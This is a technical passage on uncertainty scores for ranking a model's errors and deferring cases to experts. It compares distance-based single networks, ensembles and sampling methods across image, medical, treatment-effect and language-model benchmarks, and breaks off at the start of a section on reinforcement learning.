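Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are novel. It gets 90 of the familiar cases and 60 of the novel ones wrong. An expert has time to review 100 cases.

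| Cases the expert reviews | Errors among the other 900 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random 100 | 135 | 15% |
| All 100 novel cases | 90 | 10% |
| 100 of the 150 errors (perfect ranking of errors) | 50 | 5.6% |

A perfect novelty detector has an AUROC of 1 for separating novel cases from familiar ones. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from correct ones is only 0.68, because it gives the 90 familiar errors the same score as the 810 familiar cases the system gets right.

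### Ranking a network's own mistakes

Postels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores detect errors as inputs gradually move away from the training data. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. These datasets contain copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. The corruption doesn't change an image's correct label, so every prediction can still be marked right or wrong.

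The comparison sets six single-network methods against the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, MC dropout, and an ensemble of ten networks scored by mutual information. All results are averages over five runs.

Postels and colleagues call the property they measure calibration, but it is weaker than calibration in the usual sense. Most of these methods don't return probabilities, so expected calibration error doesn't apply to them. Postels and colleagues check only whether wrong answers tend to have higher uncertainty than correct ones. They measure this with AUROC and a new metric, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC).

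To compute rAULC, sort the $N$ predictions from least to most uncertain. Let $F_i$ be the accuracy of the first $i$ predictions and $A$ the accuracy of all of them, which is also what a random order would give on average. Then

$$\text{AULC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F_i}{A} - 1, \qquad \text{rAULC} = \frac{\text{AULC}}{\text{AULC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

where $\text{AULC}_{\text{perfect}}$ is the value for an order that puts every correct prediction before every wrong one. A perfect score has an rAULC of 1 and a random one has 0. The value is negative if the wrong predictions tend to come first. The division by the perfect value reduces the advantage that a more accurate network would otherwise have.

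Suppose four predictions, in order of increasing uncertainty, are correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The values of $F_i$ are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, and $A$ is 0.5, so the AULC is 0.33. The perfect order would give 0.58, so the rAULC is 0.57. The AUROC is 0.75, because the wrong prediction is more uncertain in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, AUROC | CIFAR-10-C, rAULC | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, rAULC |
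|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – |
| DDU, density only | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |

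MC dropout and the ensemble did best. SNGP achieved three quarters of the ensemble's AUROC gain over softmax on CIFAR-10-C, but only about two fifths on CIFAR-100-C. DDU's density did much worse than plain softmax entropy. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100, which Postels and colleagues attribute to noisy centroids.

They argue that an input's position in feature space reflects many things unrelated to whether the answer is right. For example, a truck in fog may have unusual features but still be easy to recognise. They also suggest that density methods underestimate uncertainty because these methods treat the network's weights as fixed. This is unlikely to be the main reason, since softmax entropy also comes from a network with fixed weights and did better.

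Two details of the study make the gap between DDU and the ensemble hard to interpret. First, the DDU networks were also poor at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.663 against 0.979 in the tests by DDU's developers, so part of DDU's weakness may come from these particular networks. Second, the study measured the ensemble's uncertainty by mutual information, which leaves out ambiguity. A network is likely to misclassify ambiguous images, so total entropy might have found more of the ensemble's errors.

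### Simulated driving

Postels and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, where every pixel's label can be right or wrong. One test used Cityscapes-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to photographs of real streets. The other, CARLA-C, used a driving simulator. They trained the networks on midday scenes, then lowered the sun step by step until it was below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps.

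| Method | Cityscapes-C, AUROC | Cityscapes-C, rAULC | CARLA-C, AUROC | CARLA-C, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU, density only | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

SNGP outperforms softmax entropy on three of the four datasets, although the paper claims it does so consistently. On the simulated scenes, the study's most realistic test, neither SNGP nor the ensemble clearly improves on an ordinary network using softmax entropy. SNGP is slightly behind on both AUROC and rAULC, but the differences are so small that it is fairest to call it a tie. The ensemble has a higher AUROC than softmax entropy but a lower rAULC, and MC dropout is behind on both.

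A network can perform well on average and still make a serious mistake. In one example from the darkest scenes, all the networks labelled nearly the whole sky as a building, and the softmax network was the most confident in that label.

On the simulated scenes, DDU's density was slightly worse than chance at identifying wrongly labelled pixels, which tended to have higher density than correctly labelled ones. Feature collapse could cause this, because a network that gives a dark sky the features of a building would assign it a high density and the wrong label. Postels and colleagues did not test this explanation.

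### Does stronger regularization help?

In a smaller experiment, Postels and colleagues trained networks with different strengths of regularization on handwritten digits and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. The correlation between regularization strength and rAULC was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU, 0.58 for SNGP and 0.76 for MIR.

For DUQ and MIR, a larger setting means stronger regularization, so a stronger gradient penalty made DUQ worse at ranking errors, while a stronger reconstruction loss made MIR better. For SNGP and DDU, the setting is the bound on the spectral norm, so a smaller value means stronger regularization. The paper does not make clear whether its correlations account for this. SNGP improved with less regularization if they use the bound itself, and with more if they reverse it. The correlations for SNGP and DDU therefore can't show whether spectral normalization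 helps with deferral.

The experiment has other problems too. The paper describes the networks as plain multilayer perceptrons and doesn't mention residual connections. Without those connections, bounding the weights does not preserve distances. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees also looks like a 9, so some of the predictions counted as errors are reasonable readings of the image.

### Density as a gate

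DDU's design addresses part of this criticism, because it uses density only to screen out unfamiliar inputs and then uses softmax entropy to assess the rest. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that density does not separate ambiguous familiar inputs from clear ones, so a test of density alone omits half of the method.

In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose density identifies all 100 novel cases, and entropy ranks errors among the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.8. If the system puts the novel cases first and sorts the rest by entropy, its overall AUROC for finding errors is 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the gate alone.

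The gate defers all the novel cases before any familiar one, so 40 of the first 100 reviews go to answers that were already correct. It also needs a reasonably clear boundary between familiar and novel inputs, which gradual corruption doesn't provide. If density ranks errors worse than chance, as it did on the simulated scenes, the gate may reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

The defence is plausible, but neither of the two broad comparisons tests it. Postels and colleagues used only the density, and *probly* uses only the softmax entropy when it tests how well DDU detects errors.

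### Deferring treatment decisions

A test of DUE favours single networks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used IHDP, a dataset of about 750 individuals from the Infant Health and Development Program. The task is to predict how much a treatment would change each individual's outcome, which requires training data on similar individuals, both treated and untreated. Where either group is missing, the system should refer the decision to an expert.

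DUE predicts the outcome with and without treatment, and its uncertainty is the variance of the difference between the two. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared it with an ensemble of five TARNets, a standard type of neural network for this task, and with a single TARNet that uses MC dropout. They deferred either a random share of the cases or the most uncertain ones, and measured the root-mean-square error on the rest. In a second version of the data, the test individuals differ more from the training data.

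| Method | 10% deferred, random | 10% deferred, by uncertainty | Shifted data, 50% deferred, random | Shifted data, 50% deferred, by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet with MC dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |

DUE had the lowest error in every column, but it was also more accurate when its uncertainty wasn't used. With 10% deferred, its error was 0.23 lower than the ensemble's under random deferral and 0.28 lower under deferral by uncertainty, so most of the final gap comes from better predictions. DUE's uncertainty still seems more useful, since it lowered the error by 47%, compared with 33% for the ensemble. On the shifted data, the reductions were closer, at 36% for DUE and 32% for the ensemble, and MC dropout had the largest at 45%.

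The task suits a distance-based method because many errors should come from a lack of similar training examples, which a Gaussian process measures. Each input is also a short list of attributes rather than thousands of pixels, so distances between inputs are more likely to be meaningful. The result is therefore consistent with the image tests, where a network can be wrong about an input close to its training data.

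Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that if DUE's uncertainty estimates are wrong, a system may automate decisions it should have deferred. They think the risk is smaller than with other models but say developers should evaluate it for each application.

### Selective prediction in 2026

In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer some share of the test cases, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. *probly* varies this share from zero to nearly 100% and reports the area under the resulting accuracy curve. One minus this area is the average error rate on the answered cases, as shown here:

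| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| Plain network, temperature scaling | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| DUQ | 0.8% | – |
| SNGP | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| DDU, softmax entropy only | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Same ensemble, credal wrapper | 0.3% | 7.0% |

The ensemble had less than half the plain network's error on CIFAR-10, but its advantage on ImageNet was much smaller. SNGP did worse than the plain network on both, unlike in most of Postels and colleagues' tests. The measure also depends on accuracy. With a random ranking, a model that is right 95% of the time would have an average error of 5%, and one that is right 96% of the time would have 4%. Part of the ensemble's lead may therefore come from more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. rAULC is designed to reduce this effect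 of accuracy.

Novelty detection and deferral need different scores, as temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation show most clearly. On ImageNet, both methods detected unfamiliar images better than the plain network but were worse at selective prediction. The choice of uncertainty measure also affects the two tasks differently. *probly* scored the same CIFAR-10 ensemble with entropy and with a measure based on the probability of the top class. The average error in selective prediction was about 0.3% with either measure, but the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.901 with entropy and 0.799 with the other measure.

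*SegWithU* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on medical scans, where the network labels each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). The table gives the average number of errors per 10,000 accepted voxels.

| Method | Heart MRI | Brain MRI | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature scaling | 4.68 | 0.53 | 1.64 |
| DDU, adapted for segmentation | 4.66 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
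| DUQ | 4.78 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| DUE | 3.02 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.53 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| SegWithU | 2.49 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

The ensemble did better than DUE on the heart and abdominal scans but worse on the brain scans. Its members were weaker there because each trained on only part of the data, while the single networks could use all of it. The abdominal test had only ten cases, too few to show reliably which method is better.

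SegWithU is a small module that developers add to a trained network. It applies eight fixed patterns of small changes based on the network's features and measures how much the predicted probabilities move. It learns from labelled scans to give wrong voxels higher uncertainty scores than correct ones, so it targets the errors that matter for deferral. With one pass through the main network, it matched or slightly beat the ensemble.

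Fu and colleagues also trained the module only to improve the probabilities. The Brier score was almost the same as the full method's (0.0114 compared with 0.0113), but the AUROC for finding errors fell from 0.984 to 0.708. Probabilities that are good on average can therefore still be poor at ranking which predictions are likely to be wrong.

A module that learns from past errors may miss new kinds of error. This experiment doesn't test that, because the test scans did not come from separate hospitals or scanners. It also ranks voxels, whereas a radiologist usually has to decide whether to review a whole scan. A few hundred wrong voxels may be harmless along the edge of a large organ but serious if they make up an entire small tumour.

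### Setting the threshold

A ranking tells a system which case to defer first, but not how many to defer. The best threshold depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is wrong, $C$ the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $h$ the probability that the expert is wrong. Accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of $pC$, and deferring costs $c + hC$. The system should therefore defer when

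$$p > \frac{c}{C} + h$$

If an error costs as much as 20 reviews and the expert is wrong 2% of the time, deferral is worthwhile when the model's error probability $p$ exceeds 7%. For an ambiguous input, the expert's error probability $h$ may be nearly as large as $p$, so deferral gains little. An unfamiliar input that the expert can easily recognise is a much better candidate, which makes it useful to estimate ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately.

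The deferral rule requires a probability of error. Softmax networks, SNGP and ensembles all provide one, although it may be inaccurate on shifted data. Methods that output a density do not, so their developers need labelled cases to measure how often the model is wrong at each density level.

If the only score available in the 1,000-case example is a perfect novelty detector and the expert is always right, reviewing the 100 novel cases prevents 60 errors. This is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than about 1.7 reviews. Reviewing the 900 familiar cases as well prevents another 90 errors, which is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than 10 reviews. With a better ranking of errors, the system could send the expert only the most doubtful familiar cases.

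Developers often use held-out data to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate or keeps deferrals within the number of cases people can review. A strict error target requires many labelled cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, developers need about 300 accepted cases with no errors, separate from the cases used to choose the threshold. Held-out data is also safer than training data for setting a density threshold. The Gaussians fit the training features more closely than new ones, so a threshold set on training data tends to defer too many familiar inputs.

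Conformal prediction is a more formal way to use held-out data. It returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen average probability, such as 90%, and a system can defer whenever the set has more than one label. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and it holds only on average. *probly* tested it on microscope images of mouse bone, where labels from about 15 annotators per image show how likely each label is. With one standard method, the sets contained the correct label 90% of the time, but only 74% of the images had a set whose labels had a combined probability of at least 90%.

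### Drift and needless deferral

Suppose a threshold catches 95% of novel cases and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 1% of 10,000 cases are novel, the system defers 95 novel cases and 495 familiar ones, so only 16% of deferrals are novel. The rest take up experts' time and delay decisions, and experts who see mostly routine cases may start to approve them without checking carefully. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common novel cases are.

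Now suppose conditions drift until 20% of the cases are novel. With the same threshold, the system defers 2,300 of the 10,000 cases instead of 590. If the experts can't handle that many, developers have to raise the threshold and accept more errors. (A system that acts continuously, such as a robot, may not be able to wait for an expert at all and needs an automatic fallback.)

A sudden rise in deferrals can also reveal a change in the data without labels, but only if the score responds to that change. The softmax network that confidently labelled a dark sky as a building, for example, would not have deferred those pixels. No score computed from the input alone can detect a change in the correct label for a familiar kind of input.

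*probly* also illustrates drift with a model that keeps learning from a stream of data. When inputs suddenly came from a new region, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as the model learned. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because labels there were noisier. If such a model deferred cases using a threshold on total uncertainty, it would keep deferring them long after more data had stopped helping. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn from new inputs, so its epistemic uncertainty should stay high until developers retrain it. They then need to set the threshold again.

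A single network can defer to an ensemble when it is uncertain. In timings by Postels and colleagues, SNGP took 0.44 milliseconds per image and a plain network took 0.36, so an ensemble of ten plain networks would take about 3.6. If SNGP handled every image and passed the most uncertain 20% to the ensemble, the average would be about 1.2 milliseconds. Images that SNGP gets wrong with confidence would never reach the ensemble, so developers would first need to check how many of those errors the ensemble would have caught.

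## Distance-based uncertainty on large pretrained models

Most of the networks in earlier sections learned only from the dataset whose classes they had to recognise. Many developers instead start from a model pretrained on a very large collection of images or text, then fine-tune it by continuing its training on the smaller dataset for their own task. If pretraining already prevents feature collapse, constraints on distances may be unnecessary.

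In the toy case, a network trained only to separate class A from class B doesn't need the second coordinate. If it were first trained on a hundred other tasks, some of which depended on that coordinate, its features would probably include it, and the input (2, 50) would be far from the training data in feature space. Language models get a similar variety of tasks from ordinary text, because predicting a missing word can require grammar, topic, tone or facts.

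Fine-tuning can undo the benefit, since it optimizes only for predicting the new labels. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, for example, the vision model DINOv2 was much worse at detecting images from other domains after fine-tuning.

### SNGP on BERT

Liu and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018, in the chatbot test mentioned earlier, which compared SNGP with an ensemble. The training data contained 150 sentences for each of 150 services, and the test added 1,500 requests that none of the services covered.

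| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, uncovered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 96.5% | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalization only | 95.4% | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9% | 0.941 |
| SNGP (both) | 96.6% | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of plain BERTs | 97.5% | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 97.4% | 0.973 |

Each change helped on its own, and the two together matched the ensemble. This suggests that pretraining had not made either change redundant.

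However, spectral normalization covered only one layer of BERT, the pooler, which turns BERT's summary of a sentence into the features for the classifier. The pooler has no skip connection, so a bound of 0.95 on its weights limits stretching but can't prevent collapse. The improvement therefore fits the weaker argument, that the bound prevents extreme distortions, better than it fits the residual-block result.

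SNGP and the plain network in the table may also have been fine-tuned differently. SNGP trained for 40 passes through the data, while the original BERT trained for 150 with steps twice as large. If the plain network used the longer schedule, part of SNGP's lead may come from gentler fine-tuning, which changes the pretrained features less.

### Why bounded weights do not bound attention

Extending spectral normalization to the transformer layers would not restore the guarantee. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and each token has a vector $x_i$. Attention computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average over all of them:

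$$g(x)_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l)}\,v_j$$

The vectors $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the token vectors multiplied by three weight matrices. (Transformers also divide the products $q_i^\top k_j$ by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.) Spectral normalization can bound the spectral norms of these matrices. But the weights in the average depend on products of two token vectors, so larger token vectors make attention more sensitive to changes in its input.

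Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, $s$ and $-s$, and all three matrices equal 1. The output for the first token is 0. If that token moves by a small amount $\epsilon$, its attention shifts towards $s$, and its output becomes about $\epsilon(1 + 2s^2)/3$. The layer stretches the change by a factor of 1 when $s$ is 1, 67 when $s$ is 10, and 6,667 when $s$ is 100, so no fixed limit on the stretching holds for all inputs.

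The residual connection doesn't help either. If the matrices for $q$ and $k$ equal 0.5, the matrix for $v$ equals −0.5, and $s$ is about 3.2, the output for the first token is about $-\epsilon$. The block adds this to the original $\epsilon$, which cancels the change in that token. A classifier that read only the first token would therefore miss the change, even though all three matrices have norms well below the usual bound of 1.

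Transformers also contain layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a roughly fixed length. This keeps the inputs to attention bounded, so stretching has a finite limit, but that limit can be very large. In BERT, the rescaling comes after the residual connection, so it also removes differences in length that the connection had preserved.

Even if a network perfectly preserved the distances between its inputs, those distances would be a poor measure of how much texts differ in meaning. Adding "please" to the start of a request moves every other word to a new position, so comparing the word vectors position by position gives a large distance between two requests with the same meaning.

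### Gaussian process layers on larger models

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, tested SNGP's Gaussian process output layer without the distance constraint. They added it to vision transformers with up to about 325 million parameters and to the language model T5 with up to 880 million. Their list of components does not include spectral normalization.

The table compares their large vision transformers with the wide residual networks that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch. The transformers were pretrained on JFT, a collection of at least 300 million web images. Each column lists the familiar data first, then the unfamiliar data, and all scores use the largest softmax probability.

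| Network | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, plain | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.795 |
| Residual network, SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.798 |
| Pretrained transformer, plain | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| Pretrained transformer, Gaussian process layer | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| Pretrained transformer, ensemble at fine-tuning | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.940 |
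| Full Plex model | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.954 |

Pretrained transformers did much better than residual networks on both near-OOD tests, and adding a Gaussian process layer to them improved the results very little. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest Plex model has about 22 million parameters, fewer than the residual network, and still reached 0.957 and 0.864 on these two tests. The full vision model has no Gaussian process layer and instead combines BatchEnsemble with a layer that models label noise, which Tran and colleagues found to work better on images.

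This comparison may understate what the Gaussian process layer can do, because the largest softmax probability reflects the layer's variance only indirectly. A score based on the variance itself might detect more.

The layer helped T5 more, again in a test with chatbot requests. For requests unrelated to any supported service, it raised the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.997. For unsupported requests within a supported area, such as banking, the gain was smaller, from 0.877 to 0.884. An ensemble also reached 0.884 on these harder requests, but BatchEnsemble reached 0.909 and MC dropout 0.917. Adding the Gaussian process layer to BatchEnsemble lowered BatchEnsemble's AUROC to 0.890.

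Developers can add the layer without repeating the pretraining. On ImageNet, adding it only at fine-tuning worked about as well as using it in pretraining as well. BatchEnsemble and ordinary ensembles, however, did better when Tran and colleagues used them in both stages.

They also compared ensembles with larger single models. Moving up one size took about four times as much computation, and one larger model tended to do better than an ensemble of four smaller ones. This comparison used an average over many measures, including accuracy, so it doesn't show that the larger model is better at detection.

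### What counts as unfamiliar after pretraining

CIFAR-100 contains everyday objects such as tractors and lamps, which almost certainly also appear in the hundreds of millions of web images used for pretraining. They are new to the transformer only in the sense that they are not among the ten classes used in fine-tuning. A high AUROC therefore shows that the network can detect objects outside those ten classes, but not that it could detect objects that were also absent from pretraining.

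For a large pretrained model, distance from the fine-tuning data indicates whether an input falls outside the task, but epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Developers often have no access to the pretraining data. Even if they did, most ordinary inputs would be similar to something among its billions of examples.

Medical scans are a better test of novelty because they look so different from web images. Pretraining did not help on photographs of the retina. A smaller network trained from scratch diagnosed diabetic eye disease with 90.9% accuracy, while the large pretrained transformers reached 88.7% to 90.0%.

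The retina tests also included selective prediction, in which the model declines to diagnose some scans. The table gives its average accuracy on the remaining scans as the share it declines grows. One test used scans from India after training on scans from the United States, and the other used scans showing more severe disease than the training data contained.

| Test scans | Plain transformer | Gaussian process layer | Full Plex model |
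|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (United States) | 96.2% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| From India | 89.5% | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| Familiar (mild disease at most) | 96.3% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| More severe disease | 94.4% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

The Gaussian process layer did slightly worse than the plain transformer in all four rows, including the two shifted tests, where distance awareness should matter. One explanation is that the features did not preserve the relevant distances, since nothing constrained them to. On the scans from India, declining to diagnose more scans eventually lowered every model's accuracy on the rest, so some of the most confident diagnoses were wrong.

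### Distances in frozen features

If fine-tuning discards useful differences, developers can keep an untouched copy of the pretrained model and measure distances in its features. They only need to run their familiar data through it once. Tran and colleagues did this with the Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar photographs without any fine-tuning. A nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume Gaussian classes, but it needs far more storage. For ImageNet with 768 features per image, it stores about 980 million numbers, compared with 1.4 million for the class means and shared covariance matrix used by the Mahalanobis distance.

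*Mahalanobis++* (2025) identifies a weakness of the Mahalanobis distance, which is that it depends strongly on the length of the feature vector. Suppose a class has 768 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean lies 10 units from the origin. A typical member has a squared distance of 768 from the mean, and its feature vector has a length of about 29.5. Now take an unfamiliar input whose features are at right angles to the class mean:

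- If its feature vector also has a length of 29.5, its squared distance is 968, clearly more than usual.
- If its feature vector has a length of only 20, its squared distance is 500, and it looks more familiar than the training data.

Pearce and colleagues point out that unfamiliar images often have short feature vectors. The remedy is to rescale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the means and covariance. In the example, both unfamiliar inputs then have a squared distance of about 968 whatever their original length, while familiar inputs stay near 768. The paper reports that rescaling improved detection consistently across architectures and training methods, and that the rescaled score beat nearest-neighbour and cosine scores in every case it considered. It also found that the rescaled features better fit the assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance.

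Rescaling prevents the score from detecting an input that differs only by having unusually large features, a limitation it shares with LDU's cosine similarity. The reported results suggest that this problem is rarer in practice than the opposite one.

Another difficulty is that most broad features may be irrelevant to the task. If only 10 of 768 directions help to identify an unfamiliar image, random variation in the other 758 changes the squared distance by about 39 from image to image, enough to hide a difference of 20. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, addresses this by fitting one more Gaussian to all the training data together and subtracting the distance to it. Variation that affects both distances equally then cancels.

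### Hidden states of language models

Similar scores work on the text that a language model generates. The model produces an answer one token at a time, and each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Earlier work had found that density scores for whole answers were ineffective. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead scores the tokens separately:

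1. Generate answers to a set of reference prompts, and record the hidden state of every generated token after each layer.
2. For each layer $l$, compute the mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$ of these hidden states.
3. For a new answer with $T$ tokens, compute the average squared distance at each layer:

$$U_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_{l,t}-\mu_l)^\top\Sigma_l^{-1}(h_{l,t}-\mu_l)$$

4. In the supervised version, use answers of known quality to train a second, inexpensive model that combines the scores from all layers into one estimate of uncertainty.

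A simplified calculation shows why scoring each token separately might help. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens whose hidden states vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 directions. A whole-answer score averages the 20 hidden states and then measures how unusual the average is, while a token-level score measures how unusual each hidden state is and then averages the results. Both scores are typically about 1,000, but across ordinary answers the whole-answer score has a standard deviation of about 45, compared with about 10 for the token-level score.

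| Change in the answer | Whole-answer score | Token-level score |
|---|---|---|
| One token moves by 20 units | Rises by 20 (0.4 standard deviations) | Rises by 20 (2 standard deviations) |
| All tokens move by 4 units in the same direction | Rises by 320 (7 standard deviations) | Rises by 16 (1.6 standard deviations) |

The token-level score is better at finding a single odd token, such as a wrong date in an otherwise ordinary sentence, while the whole-answer score is better at detecting a shift that affects every token, which an unusual topic might cause.

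The paper tested its methods on eleven datasets by letting the model withhold its most uncertain answers, and also tested them on checking individual claims. It reports that the token-level distance performs at least as well as the best existing methods. The supervised version needs answers that have already been marked, and it may miss kinds of error that don't appear in them.

### Novel prompts and false answers

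Even a perfect novelty detector would accept some false answers and reject some correct ones. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might reply "Sydney". The question is common, and so are sentences that mention Sydney and Australia together, so the hidden states may look entirely normal and the detector would accept the answer. A request to sort a list of invented words is new, so the detector would reject the answer, even though many models can sort such a list without mistakes.

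The choice of reference prompts adds to the problem. If developers fit the Gaussian to medical questions, a question about cooking will be far from them, even if the model learned a great deal about cooking in pretraining. A question about a rare disease may be close, even if the model never learned the answer. The distance then measures whether a prompt belongs to the intended use. This helps if the system should stick to medicine, but it is a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

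Distance can still be related to whether a model's output is true. A model may produce unusual hidden states when it has little relevant information, and a supervised score can be trained to detect which deviations tend to accompany errors. But this relationship is statistical, and the minimax argument for distance awareness doesn't establish it, so developers have to check it for each model and task.

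### Single-pass scores against repeated sampling

The main alternatives to distance scores on language models ask one model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses words, and measure how much the answers agree. They use a single model rather than an ensemble of separately trained ones.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed uncertainty methods for language models and tested 21 of them on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and DeepSeek-V3. Two methods based on agreement between answers, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Deg is the fraction of ordered pairs of answers that disagree, including each answer's pair with itself, and EigV is the number of different meanings. If four of five answers mean the same thing and one differs, 8 of the 25 pairs disagree, so Deg is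 0.32 and EigV is 2. Both methods can also use degrees of similarity instead of a yes-or-no judgment of whether two answers agree.

The survey classifies methods by what they need as well as by how they work:

| Method | Approach | Access to the model's internals | Extra training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Single pass | Yes | None | Low |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Single pass | Yes | None | Low |
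| Deg, EigV | Repeated sampling | No | None | Medium |
| Ensemble of lightly fine-tuned copies | Ensemble | Yes | Fine-tuning | High |
| Deep ensemble | Ensemble | Yes | Full training | High |

Ou and colleagues class the plain Mahalanobis distance as a measure of uncertainty about the input, and Deg and EigV as measures of uncertainty from generating the answer. This partly explains why agreement does better at finding wrong answers. A model that has to guess will often guess differently each time, even on a familiar kind of question. But agreement fails if the model gives the same false answer every time, much as an ensemble fails when all its members make the same mistake.

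Ou and colleagues also found that results depend on the task and on whether the model reasons step by step before it answers, so the overall ranking may not hold for every use. The ranking also doesn't directly contradict the good results for token-level distances, which come from different datasets and in some cases from training on marked answers.

Computing distances still takes much less computation than sampling more answers. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, one distance requires about 4,096² multiplications per token and layer. A standard transformer layer has about twelve times that many weights, so scoring every layer adds roughly 8% to the computation. Generating five more answers adds about 500%, and the system then has to compare their meanings. A system could compute a distance for every answer and sample more only when the distance is large, but it would miss false answers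 with normal hidden states.

Larger models had lower uncertainty estimates in Ou and colleagues' tests, as wider networks did in Kirsch's tests of ensemble disagreement. Some of this decrease is appropriate if the larger models are more often right. But an uncertainty threshold set on a small model will defer fewer cases on a large one, and may defer too few.

Most of the evidence needed to decide whether distance constraints are still useful for the largest language models is missing. BERT and the T5 models in *Plex* have fewer than a billion parameters, and their tests involve choosing from a fixed list of services, not writing free text. None of these studies compares a large generative model with and without a Gaussian process layer or spectral normalization, or measures how much fine-tuning on conversations collapses its hidden states. Outside researchers can run such tests only on models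 with public weights. If a model is available only through its developer's online service, they can compare repeated answers but can't compute distances between hidden states.

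## Distance-based uncertainty in reinforcement learning and control

When a network controls a robot, each action it chooses helps determine its next input, unlike a classifier's answer about an image. A small mistake can therefore lead to an unfamiliar situation, where the network makes larger mistakes. If a robot has a 1% chance of leaving familiar situations at each step and never returns to them, it will leave them in 63% of 100-step runs.

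In reinforcement learning, the network (the agent) learns from rewards. At each step it observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Many agents train a value network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The usual training target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

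Taking the maximum tends to select actions whose values the network overestimates. If ten actions all have a true value of 0 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average. The network then trains on this inflated number, which passes the error back to earlier states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an extra error of 0.1 in every update can build up to 10.

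An agent that keeps acting can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action. But the states it visits change as its policy changes, so an uncertainty estimate fitted early in training soon goes out of date.

### Penalizing values far from the data

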